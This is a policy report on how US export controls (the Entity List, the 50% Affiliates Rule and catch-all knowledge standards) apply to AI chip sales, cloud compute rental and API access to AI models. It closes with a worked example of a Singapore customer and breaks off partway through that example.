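# Can Cloud and AI Model Providers Judge Who Is a Restricted User? Catch-All and List-Based Export Controls

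## Lists, catch-all controls and the three kinds of access to AI

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. In the United States, most items with both civilian and military uses fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. US officials first applied these rules to AI mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how officials have since extended the rules to cloud services that let foreign customers use chips they do not possess and, in June 2026, to two AI models from the American company Anthropic. With each step, more companies have had to find out more about their customers.

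A Singapore company might ask to rent a thousand AI chips from a cloud provider, a business that rents out computing power in its data centres. The company is on no government's list, its papers are in order and it can pay. Who should decide whether it may rent the chips, and on what evidence? An official reviewing an application could decide, or the provider's own sales and compliance staff could, but they would have different facts to work from.

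A roughly similar deal took place in 2025. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes how Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. rented computing power from Nscale, a British AI cloud company, at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The contract covered 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Spring accounted for nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 revenue of $33 million. Dina cites Financial Times reporting that Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, that it used the Norwegian site to access chips it could not buy in China, and that the arrangement was legal. Nscale did not name its biggest customer in the prospectus for its New York share listing. Spring's name appears in a loan agreement that Nscale filed separately, but ByteDance's name appears in neither document. These filings show only what an outsider could have learned, and Nscale may have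 known much more.

### Licences, lists and catch-all controls

An export licence is government permission for a particular export, transfer or service. To get one, the seller tells the government, sometimes in considerable detail, what it wants to supply, who will receive it and what for. For example, when a company wants to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for the employee's passport, visa and résumé, the technology's official classification, and an account of what the employee will do with it that is more specific than "for research purposes" (*Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons*, 2024). BIS's stated policy is to approve such applications if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorised uses or users, and if the applicant accepts conditions, including a yearly report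 on the employee's status.

Licences for AI chips can depend on more than who first receives them. For chips going from the United States to China and Macau, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists what an applicant must show. The recipient must screen its own customers so that prohibited users cannot access the chips remotely. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that models trained on them will not go to any end user (whoever finally uses the item) that the licence does not disclose, unless BIS agrees. So even when the government makes the decision, it relies largely on facts the seller has gathered.

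Most exports need no licence, so sellers need a way to tell which ones do. The simpler way is a list-based control, a rule triggered by an item, party or country that the government has named in advance. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number, and the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom exports need a licence. It also sorts countries into groups. The most relevant here is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The lists work in combination, so the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. A seller who knows the item, the buyer's name and the destination can in principle look up whether a licence is needed.

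A catch-all control requires a licence even for unlisted items or parties when the seller knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or when the government tells the seller of one. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that an item of US origin that is missing from the Commerce Control List still falls under the EAR's controls on end uses and end users. For example, a maker of ordinary laboratory pumps can sell them almost anywhere without a licence, but not to a buyer that it knows is producing chemical weapons. The EAR's definition of "knows" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true.

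Lists and catch-all controls are useful together because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Lists are easy to check and give certainty, since two sellers who check the same list should reach the same answer, and an official can later establish whether they did. But officials have to learn of a danger before they can list it, and a listed company can trade under another name. Catch-all controls deal with dangers officials did not foresee, and they draw on things that perhaps only the seller has noticed, such as a technical question that does not fit the customer's stated business. However, they require a private firm to make a security judgment for which it may have little training. The firm also has a financial reason to approve customers it should refuse, since every refusal loses a sale.

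AI is hard to control through lists. Cremean observes that in the six years after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, the United States was slow to write list-based controls on AI, although it had flagged AI as a high-risk emerging technology. The controls it did write mostly covered hardware. Cremean's explanation is that agencies held back because many controls on AI software would not work. That is plausible, but it leaves the agencies with only the catch-all to keep AI software from the customers they worry about.

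Many rules mix the two methods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026 on rented computing power, starts from listed chips and a listed group of countries. It then requires a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered there. There is no list of these companies. A restricted user, then, is any person or organisation that a rule bars from access without a licence, whether by name or by description. When a rule uses a description, someone has to find out who fits it.

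### Three kinds of access

How hard that work is and how serious a mistake would be both depend on which kind of access to AI the customer gets. There are at least three kinds.

The first is a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model. The customer receives the whole model as a file, so the transaction resembles a traditional export. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control powers because they are the actual technology. Once the customer has the file, the developer has no practical way to get it back. It can cancel the contract and sue, but it cannot delete the file from the customer's machines or from those of anyone who receives a further copy. It also cannot see what a holder does with the model unless the holder reports it.

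When a customer rents computing power, the chips stay where they are. The customer logs in from elsewhere, loads its own programs and data, and takes away the results. The provider can end this access by closing the account, and the November 2026 rule relies on that. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already supplying significant computing power to the companies in question have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. But closing an account does not undo what the customer has already done. A customer that has spent four months training a model can leave with the weights, which, like any other copy, cannot then be recalled.

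During a rental, the provider can observe at least how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and who pays. It is less clear whether the provider can tell what the chips are computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes controls on remote access as a shift from blocking separate shipments to managing how customers accumulate and use computing power over time. A cloud provider under such a rule has to monitor customers' use throughout the rental.

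Customers can also use a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The provider keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and the customer receives only output, such as text, computer code or an analysis. This kind of access is the easiest to cut off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received the June order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and was removing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all its customers the same day. It could not have done this if customers had already downloaded the weights. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Even when access is cut off, users keep any output the model has already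 produced.

The model provider can also see more of what its users do than the other kinds of supplier can, because every request and answer passes through servers that it controls or contracts for. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. But the provider may know very little about who its users are. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, an opinion piece critical of the June order, points out that an account takes an email address, an IP address and a registration form, that the form does not ask for nationality, and that a commercial virtual private network easily disguises a user's location. A user who is allowed to use the model can also pass its answers to someone who is not. A company that rents out a thousand chips probably knows more about who its customer is, because it has probably negotiated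 a contract with them, but it may have only a rough idea of what the customer is running.

Lawyers disagree about whether use through an API is an export. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers shipments and transmissions out of the United States and the release of technology or source code to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Industry has relied on them for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June order nonetheless treated API access as a "release". Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* attributes the difficulty to the way lawmakers designed the powers. They designed them for separate transfers of an identifiable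 item, but a model behind an API is a service that people can use at any time.

### Three judgments about a customer

"Knowing the customer" means judging who the customer is, who owns or controls it, and what it will do with the access. These three judgments rest on different evidence, and a customer can pass one and fail another.

Identity is the most familiar of these. A company's identity includes a registered name, an address and people entitled to sign, while an individual's is a name and perhaps a passport. A provider usually also wants to know where the customer is, but US law sometimes makes nationality matter instead. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It needs a licence only if exporting the same technology to that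 country would need one, and lawful permanent residents of the United States are among those exempt.

An employer can comply with this rule because it has its engineers' papers on file, but compliance is harder for a model provider with hundreds of millions of users. The June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, including Americans. An essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that the government could, in principle, have used a list-based control instead by giving the models their own classification number. That would have made clear which item was controlled, but it would not have helped Anthropic identify which of its users were foreign.

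Checking a company's identity does not establish who owns it. Spring is a Singapore company, and a provider that checked its registration would have found nothing false. But a chip exporter that checked only registration could break the law. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that a licence requirement from November 2023 still applies. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the subsidiary operates. The November 2026 rule applies the same parent-company test to large-scale rental. It also requires data centres to look into "direct or indirect ownership or control". Control can be harder to trace than shareholdings, because a minority investor may appoint the directors,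 or a firm with no Chinese parent on paper may take instructions from someone in Shenzhen.

The third judgment, about use, concerns the future, and when the contract is signed the main evidence is often what the customer says. Use can also decide whether a licence is needed when identity and ownership are clear. BIS left "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people next, out of the November 2026 rule. A ByteDance subsidiary, for example, could rent two large blocks of identical chips in the same building, one to rank videos and the other to train a language model. The customer and its ultimate parent are the same for both, but on the face of the rule only the language model requires a licence. The subsidiary could also move work from one block to the other the next month. Morrison Foerster points out that the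 control also applies to such changes after the original export, so a provider's judgment about use can be right at first and later become wrong.

The kind of access determines how much time a provider has to get these judgments right. It has to settle all three before handing over model weights, because it will have no later opportunity. A cloud or model provider can start with a provisional answer, monitor use, and withdraw access if that answer proves wrong, although it may find out too late to prevent the harm. No single party holds all the evidence. Providers have the contracts, payments and usage records, while governments may have intelligence about who is behind a shell company. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether the intelligence community is now best placed to make enforcement credible.

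The corporate register would probably be enough to identify the Singapore company requesting a thousand chips. Finding its ultimate parent could take real investigation. In Spring's case, the public learned who the parent was from newspaper reporters, more than a year after Nscale first signed the loan for the chips. On the day the company signs, there is no workload to inspect for evidence of how it will use the chips.

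## What lists of named parties catch and what they miss

The quickest check a cloud provider can run on the Singapore company asking for a thousand chips is to search for its name on the US government's lists. The main list for export controls is the Entity List, which BIS created in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and has since widened to cover almost any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. If the company is on it, the provider knows that the government objects to the company, but an unlisted company may still belong to a listed one or be buying on its behalf.

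### How a company gets on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) restates that the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can therefore list a company before anyone has shown that it did something wrong. A member agency proposes a party, and a majority vote adds it. Removing a party or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

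BIS relied on risk in this way when it filed a rule on 23 November 2026 adding seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. The best known is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US investigators had been examining its dealings with the chipmaker Nvidia. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, and notes that the rule does not say a diversion occurred.

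Each entry on the list specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. For Megaspeed and the other six, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, so an American-made office printer needs a licence just as an AI chip does. BIS reviews their applications with a presumption of denial. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as barring Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors. That is probably about right in practice, although exporters can always apply for a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Rented computing power is a harder case, because the listing restricts items and a customer who rents receives a service.

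The licence requirement applies when a listed company is the purchaser, the end user, or an intermediate or final consignee. A seller therefore has to screen everyone in the deal, including parties that pay it nothing. The government publishes a Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other lists of restricted parties. Screening software compares the names and addresses in an order with that list and flags exact and near matches. A compliance officer then works out whether, say, the "Apex Enterprise Solutions" in the order is the Singapore firm that BIS listed alongside Megaspeed or an unrelated business with a similar name. The seller has to screen existing customers again as the list changes.

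Some entries are addresses that BIS associates with large amounts of diversion, such as the offices of firms that provide corporate secretarial services. A seller needs a licence to supply any company operating at one of these addresses, whatever its name. This catches some new shell companies, but only while they stay at a listed address.

A seller can break these rules without knowing it, for example when its screening software misses a misspelt name. The licence requirement depends on who the other party is, and BIS can hold an exporter strictly liable, which means it need not prove knowledge or carelessness. BIS considers knowledge only when it calculates the penalty. The case for strict liability is that anyone can search the list, and that excusing ignorance would give the most protection to the sellers with the worst screening.

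Lists have advantages over asking each seller to judge its customers. A search costs very little per customer, so even a model provider with hundreds of millions of accounts could screen them all. The result does not depend on how a salesperson feels about a Chinese surname, and officials are accountable for deciding who is listed.

A listed company also knows whom to petition if it objects. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic components, took about ten days to get BIS approval to resume normal business. It also reports that BIS removed one Chinese entity from the list. A smaller company might well wait longer, but a customer that a cloud provider quietly turns down may never learn why and has no equivalent body to petition.

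### Companies the list does not name

A listing has usually covered less of a company than the name suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to the named company and to any branch in the same country that was not "legally distinct" (a separate legal person). A separately registered subsidiary was not covered unless BIS listed it too. In one BIS example, a listed Chinese company has a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not cover that office unless BIS had listed it separately or there was information that the goods were really for the Chinese company. Only three entries on the list applied worldwide.

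This is why the November 2026 rule has separate entries for Megaspeed companies in different countries. It also lists "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore and the Thai company. A seller that searched the Entity List for any of these names a month earlier would have found nothing. Other names can stay hidden for much longer. Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, sold for years to a listed Chinese military university that used an alias.

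A listed company can also set up a new company that isn't on the list. Registering a company takes a few days in many countries, but listing it requires evidence, a vote by several departments and a published rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes this as a recurring problem. It had often published further rules to add affiliates of listed companies, but those companies could still create more. BIS doesn't say how many listed companies do this or how soon after listing, so it is hard to judge how much trade escapes the controls this way. Its complaint about the time and staff it was spending on follow-up listings suggests that the cases were not rare.

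Even when officials are already investigating a company, the listing may come late. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a news summary, dates the start of the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed to 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June 2025, US and Singaporean officials inspected its site and interviewed its chief executive at the time. The listing came about 17 months after that visit. Until then, a supplier that relied on the Entity List would have found no match and, unless someone told it about the investigation, would have had no official reason to hesitate. Some of the delay occurs because the committee needs facts it can state, and officials may also prefer not to warn a company they are still investigating.

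The government can also delay a listing deliberately. In 2025 the interagency committee approved listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of June 2026 the administration had not listed them, because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* adds that BIS had not updated the list since the previous October, the longest gap in over a decade.

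The DeepSeek case weakens the argument that lists make the government answerable. BIS publishes its decision and a reason when it lists a company, but the administration publishes nothing when it decides not to list one. The public learned of the decision not to list DeepSeek from unnamed sources. A cloud provider that screened DeepSeek in the spring of 2026 would have found no match, the same result as for a company no official had ever worried about. "No match" can mean that the government looked at a company and found nothing, has not looked, or found a great deal and decided to wait.

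Finally, lists miss parties that officials have never heard of, such as a company registered last month and almost every individual who opens an account with a model provider. Some rules avoid this problem by listing approved buyers instead, which excludes unknown companies until someone vouches for them. Ordinary API accounts pose a more basic problem, because the provider can only screen the name the user typed in.

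### The 50% rule

BIS tried to close the gap for subsidiaries with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. It extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they hold 50% or more, even if that company is not itself listed. Direct and indirect holdings both count, and the stakes of several listed companies are added together. BIS applied the same test to its separate list of military end users and to some parties under Treasury sanctions. The rule covers subsidiaries in any foreign country, so the separately registered Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Chinese company would be restricted without its own entry.

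The idea came from the Treasury Department, whose Office of Foreign Assets Control has long used a 50% rule for sanctions. If people or companies under blocking sanctions together own at least half of a company, the Treasury treats that company as blocked too. BIS calculates ownership the same way, but the Treasury's rule has heavier consequences. Americans may not deal with a blocked company without authorisation, and they must freeze and report any of its property they hold. The BIS rule only requires a licence, and only for items subject to the EAR, though it also binds foreign sellers who pass American items on. BIS argued that companies already checking ownership for the Treasury would find the new rule manageable. That is partly true, but the two lists do not name the same companies, so a seller cannot simply reuse its old results.

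Suppose company A is on the Entity List and owns 60% of B, which owns 50% of C. Neither B nor C is listed. A's restrictions apply to B because A owns at least half of it. They also apply to C, so a seller needs a licence for both, even though A's economic stake in C is only 30% (60% of 50%). The rule does not multiply the percentages. It counts as owners both listed companies and "unlisted entities that are subject to" the restrictions because of who owns them. B is therefore an owner under the rule, and its 50% stake in C meets the threshold.

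The Bureau of Industry and Security gives an example with an even smaller stake. Two listed companies hold 35% and 15% of a third company, which owns half of a fourth company. The fourth company falls under the rule, although the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is just 25%.

Now suppose two listed companies hold 30% and 25% of B. Neither holds half, but the rule adds their stakes together, and the combined 55% makes B restricted. If the two companies' list entries have different terms, the stricter terms apply to B, even if they are the terms for the company with the smaller stake. If the 25% holder cut its stake to 19%, the total would fall to 49% and the automatic restriction would end.

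Applying the threshold level by level gives some odd results. If A owned 49% of B and B owned all of C, the rule would restrict neither B nor C, although A would have a 49% interest in C, far more than the 30% that was enough in the first example. This happens because the rule uses shareholding as a stand-in for control. A company with half or more of the shares in another can usually decide, or at least block, what that company does, and that company can do the same to the next one down. The approach is reasonable, but a listed company that knows the threshold can keep its holdings just below it.

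Under the rule, the Consolidated Screening List would no longer contain everyone subject to Entity List restrictions, so a seller could search it correctly, find nothing and still need a licence. If a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner but cannot establish the size of the owner's stake, the rule treats this as a red flag, meaning the seller has to inquire before going ahead. The seller must then determine the stake, obtain a licence or identify an exception. A licence application has to name the listed owner, describe the search for the figure and explain why it failed. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* called the new duty to investigate customers' ownership "eye-popping".

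A seller that does not know there is a listed owner is in a worse position, because it is still strictly liable. Strict liability is harder to defend here than for listed names, because a seller can always search a public list but may be unable to see the share register of a private company in a country that keeps such records closed. BIS accepted that ownership data can be scarce and pointed sellers to commercial screening services. It estimated the burden at 245 extra licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 120 hours of form-filling for all exporters together. That estimate leaves out the research a seller must do before it knows whether to apply, which is presumably most of the work.

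The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. But on 5 November 2026 BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China extended its own suspensions of several measures against American companies for the same two months, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

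In early December 2026, the older "legally distinct" test applies again. In the worked example, A's listing would not create a licence requirement for B or C unless BIS had named them or the goods were really for A. In September 2025, after consulting four other departments, BIS concluded that this test was not sufficient to protect national security, and neither suspension notice withdraws that conclusion. The Treasury's separate rule remains in force, so a seller must still trace owners who are under blocking sanctions, and it may have to start tracing Entity List owners again in January.

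### Control without shares, and purpose

Even if the Affiliates Rule had been in force, it would have done little to help a cloud provider judge a customer like Spring, the ByteDance subsidiary that rented chips in Norway. The rule extends a list, so it reaches a subsidiary only if an owner is already on that list, and a Chinese headquarters is not enough. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this by taking into account where the ultimate parent is based.

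Counting shares also does not always reveal who controls a company. A listed company might lend a start-up all of the start-up's funding and provide its only contract while holding none of its shares. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells sellers to treat a significant minority stake, overlapping board members or other signs of control as a red flag. These signs call for further checks but do not trigger the restriction by themselves. The End-User Review Committee can list such a start-up by name, but this involves the same delays as any other listing. AI developers whose terms of service ban customers based on ownership have the same difficulty identifying control, as do data centres that must check for it under the remote-access rule.

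A customer's ownership is also weak evidence of what it will do. A listed company's subsidiary may want chips for something harmless, and the Affiliates Rule lets the committee exempt affiliates that pose no significant risk of diversion. But a Singapore company with three local shareholders and no listed owner could rent a thousand chips and give the login details to a listed laboratory. Searches of its share register would find nothing wrong, even though the register was complete and accurate. The Affiliates Rule does not address this case, though its guidance notes that the EAR's separate restrictions on end uses and end users can apply to a company whoever owns it.

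## How a catch-all control makes a seller judge its customer

A company that is on no list and has no listed owner can still want a thousand chips to design missiles. Under a catch-all control, whether a sale to that company is legal depends partly on what the seller knows, so the regulations have to define what counts as knowing and what a seller must do when it only suspects.

### Why governments added catch-alls to their lists

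During the 1980s Iraq bought machine tools, chemicals and electronics from Western companies for its missile, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. Much of this equipment was not on any control list or fell just below the technical thresholds for control. A lathe slightly less accurate than the listed kind can still make missile parts. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, and the Commerce Department wrote it into its regulations in 1991. American exporters now needed a licence even for an unlisted item if they knew that the buyer wanted it for a missile, chemical weapons or biological weapons project in a country of concern. The United States already had a similar rule for nuclear uses.

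European governments had the same gap, and the single market created another. Once it had removed customs checks between member states, a buyer whom one country would refuse could order through a neighbour with weaker rules. The European Union's first common regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), from 1994, therefore included a catch-all. Its successor, Regulation 2021/821, has several. Article 4 covers unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction, for military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 covers unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Lists written to stop weapons had left out many of the monitoring systems that European companies sold to governments in the Middle East and North Africa before the uprisings of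 2011.

The EU's common list changes slowly because it mostly follows agreements among dozens of governments, any of which can block an addition. Articles 9 and 10 let member states act sooner. Under Article 9, one member state can control an unlisted item by itself for reasons of public security or human rights. If that state publishes a national list, Article 10 lets other member states require a licence for the items on it once they have told the exporter of their concern.

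Japan recently shifted some of the judgment from government to sellers. It had used catch-all controls since 2002, but under those aimed at conventional weapons, an exporter selling an unlisted item to most countries needed a licence only if the trade ministry said so. Since October 2025, exporters of certain higher-risk items have had to assess the end use and end user themselves. The ministry can now also require a licence for exports to trusted countries, which were previously exempt, if it suspects the goods will be sent on to another country. The older arrangement depended on officials hearing about a suspicious order before it shipped, which they often have no way of doing.

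### The uses and users that US law restricts

Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS's *Part 736* lets a person proceed without a licence unless the regulations "affirmatively state such a requirement". Part 744 contains the catch-all exceptions to this default. BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions* begins with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities. Part 744's restrictions cover every item subject to the EAR, listed or not, unless a particular section is narrower.

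The section on military end users covers only a specified set of items for China, whereas for Russia it covers everything subject to the EAR. A "military end user" can be a private company if its work supports weapons production. A separate section on military intelligence covers all items for China too, so a seller who knows that its customer works for the Chinese army's intelligence service needs a licence to send it even ordinary goods such as office chairs.

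The supercomputer section depends on a machine's performance and size, not its purpose. It applies to specified chips and computers, among other items, when the seller knows they are going into a system, located in Macau or a D:5 country, that can perform 100 quadrillion double-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, about half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power added another section, § 744.24. Morrison Foerster puts its threshold at 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power, in one data centre or in several that work as a unit. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so roughly 333 of them reach the threshold.

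These sections require different evidence. A provider can calculate computing capacity and can often trace a company's headquarters through documents. It is much harder to show that a customer's fluid dynamics simulation is for a warhead and not a satellite launcher, because the physics is largely the same.

Most of part 744 concerns items, so it is hard to apply to a business that rents out machines without shipping them. Section 744.6 fills part of this gap by restricting what "US persons" may do. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to "support" certain end uses, and BIS counts financing, servicing and negotiating as support, even if no American item is involved. An American engineer at a British cloud company is a US person, even though the company is not.

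BIS (2009) applied this section to the cloud in an opinion for a company that could not see the programs its customers ran. BIS concluded that renting out computing capacity was a service rather than an export, so § 744.6 applied if the provider knew that it would directly assist a missile project in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons project anywhere. The provider did not have to ask users their nationality, but if it knew that a user would be working on missiles, it should take the user's location into account. The section has since become stricter, and a licence requirement can now arise when the US person knows that the service "may assist or benefit" a restricted use.

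Even so, § 744.6 covers only some of the uses that worry officials. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending it to services for foreign militaries and more intelligence agencies. As of January 2026, BIS's guide to the regulations still described the section as concerned with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. It does not cover an American who helps a Chinese company train an ordinary commercial chatbot, unless that person knows of one of those uses.

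### What counts as knowing

BIS's *Part 772* defines knowledge to include both certainty, or near certainty, that something is so and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness from a seller's behaviour, even if no one admits to a belief about the customer. They can infer it from conscious disregard of a known fact, as when a sales manager learns that a Chinese missile institute is funding a customer and signs the contract anyway. Wilful avoidance also counts, for example if the manager hears there is a worrying report about the customer and tells the staff not to open it.

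This wording has been in the EAR since 1996. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes how BIS has recently begun to rely on all of it, notably in a July 2025 settlement. It also points out that US anti-bribery law has used the same idea since 1988 to deal with companies that pay bribes through agents. So large companies have had practice with it, but a company usually has far fewer agents to judge than a cloud provider has customers.

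BIS explains how to apply the standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which starts with red flags, or signs that something may be wrong with a transaction. One example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Others include a buyer who declines installation that is included in the price, offers cash when the terms call for financing, or lists a freight forwarder as the final destination. Newer red flags deal with people and technology, such as a new customer that shares some senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List, particularly if the seller used to supply that company with similar items.

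BIS added guidance for AI chips in May 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) counts eleven new red flags in it. They include a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered, a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips, and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its own users are not headquartered in China. The last red flag pressures cloud companies that buy chips to investigate their customers, because their suppliers now look for that confirmation.

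If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer tells it. Under the guidance, "there is no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire" unless the regulations expressly impose one. If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end use, end user or destination, and may go ahead if the answers explain what looked wrong. If it goes ahead without such an explanation, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" in the legal sense. A seller that is still worried can refuse the deal, or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application, and wait for a response.

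The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that a signed statement about end use cannot by itself outweigh other signs of a violation. A refusal to sign does not always indicate wrongdoing, because a customer in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to it. The firm suggests asking instead for a commitment to share accurate information, but admits that this makes the contract less certain.

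BIS forbids sellers from trying to protect themselves by avoiding information about a customer, which it calls "self-blinding". A company must not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will use a product for. It also needs a way for staff to pass concerns to senior people, since a salesperson's knowledge can count as the company's. BIS usually treats a deliberate policy of avoiding bad news as grounds for a heavier penalty.

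But the ban covers only information that the seller would have received anyway. The cloud company in the 2009 opinion never saw its customers' programs, so it had no information to cut off. A provider that normally keeps usage logs but switches them off for one customer does cut off information. This creates an uncomfortable incentive, because a provider that has always looked less closely at its customers will have fewer red flags to answer for than a more watchful one with similar services.

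### When the government tells the seller

A seller can also come under a catch-all without knowing anything bad about its customer. Most of the end-use sections let BIS inform a company that specified transactions need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a restricted use or user. BIS usually does this in an is-informed letter addressed to that company alone. The company must then get a licence for those transactions or stop them, whatever it thinks of the customer.

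In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS put chips of that class under a general rule that October. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also a letter. Letters are quick and let officials act on intelligence they can't publish. They can also be unfair, because a competitor without a letter may still be free to make the sale, and the recipient may see little of the evidence against its customer.

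The letter replaces the seller's judgment only for the transactions it describes. Under Part 744, a seller that has received no notice must still comply if it has knowledge. BIS also sends milder warnings, which it calls red flag letters, about particular customers. These impose no licence requirement of their own, but they give the seller a reason to inquire, and the seller cannot later claim to have been unaware of it.

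### The Singapore company, twice

Suppose the Singapore company from the beginning of this report asks to rent a thousand B200 chips from an American cloud provider for four months. The chips are already in a data centre in Norway. Together they come to about 36 million TPP, three times the threshold in § 744.24, so the provider needs a licence if it knows that the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. If the company instead wanted to buy the chips and install them in Singapore, the seller would need a licence unless the ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States, because the November 2026 rule also covers shipments of such chips to Singapore.

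In the first version, nothing looks wrong. The company has sold route-planning software to shipping lines for six years and wants to train a model on their data. Its engineers ask sensible questions, and it accepts the usual monthly payments. Under the general guidance, the provider could take all this on trust, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule requires data centres to investigate ownership. The provider obtains the share register, identifies two Singaporean founders and a local investment fund, and finds no sign that anyone else is in control, so it can sign the contract without a licence. If the provider learns in the third month that a Chinese AI developer secretly controls the company, it then has knowledge and cannot simply carry on until the contract ends.

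The second version has three red flags. The company is five weeks old and has no business record. It offers to pay for all four months in advance, although the provider's terms call for monthly payments. It also at first declines to name its ultimate parent. When the provider asks about each of these, the company replies that its founders set it up for this one project, that its investors have already put up the money, and that its parent is a Cayman Islands holding company whose investors are confidential. It supplies a letter in which a Singapore law firm states that no investor from China has a controlling interest.

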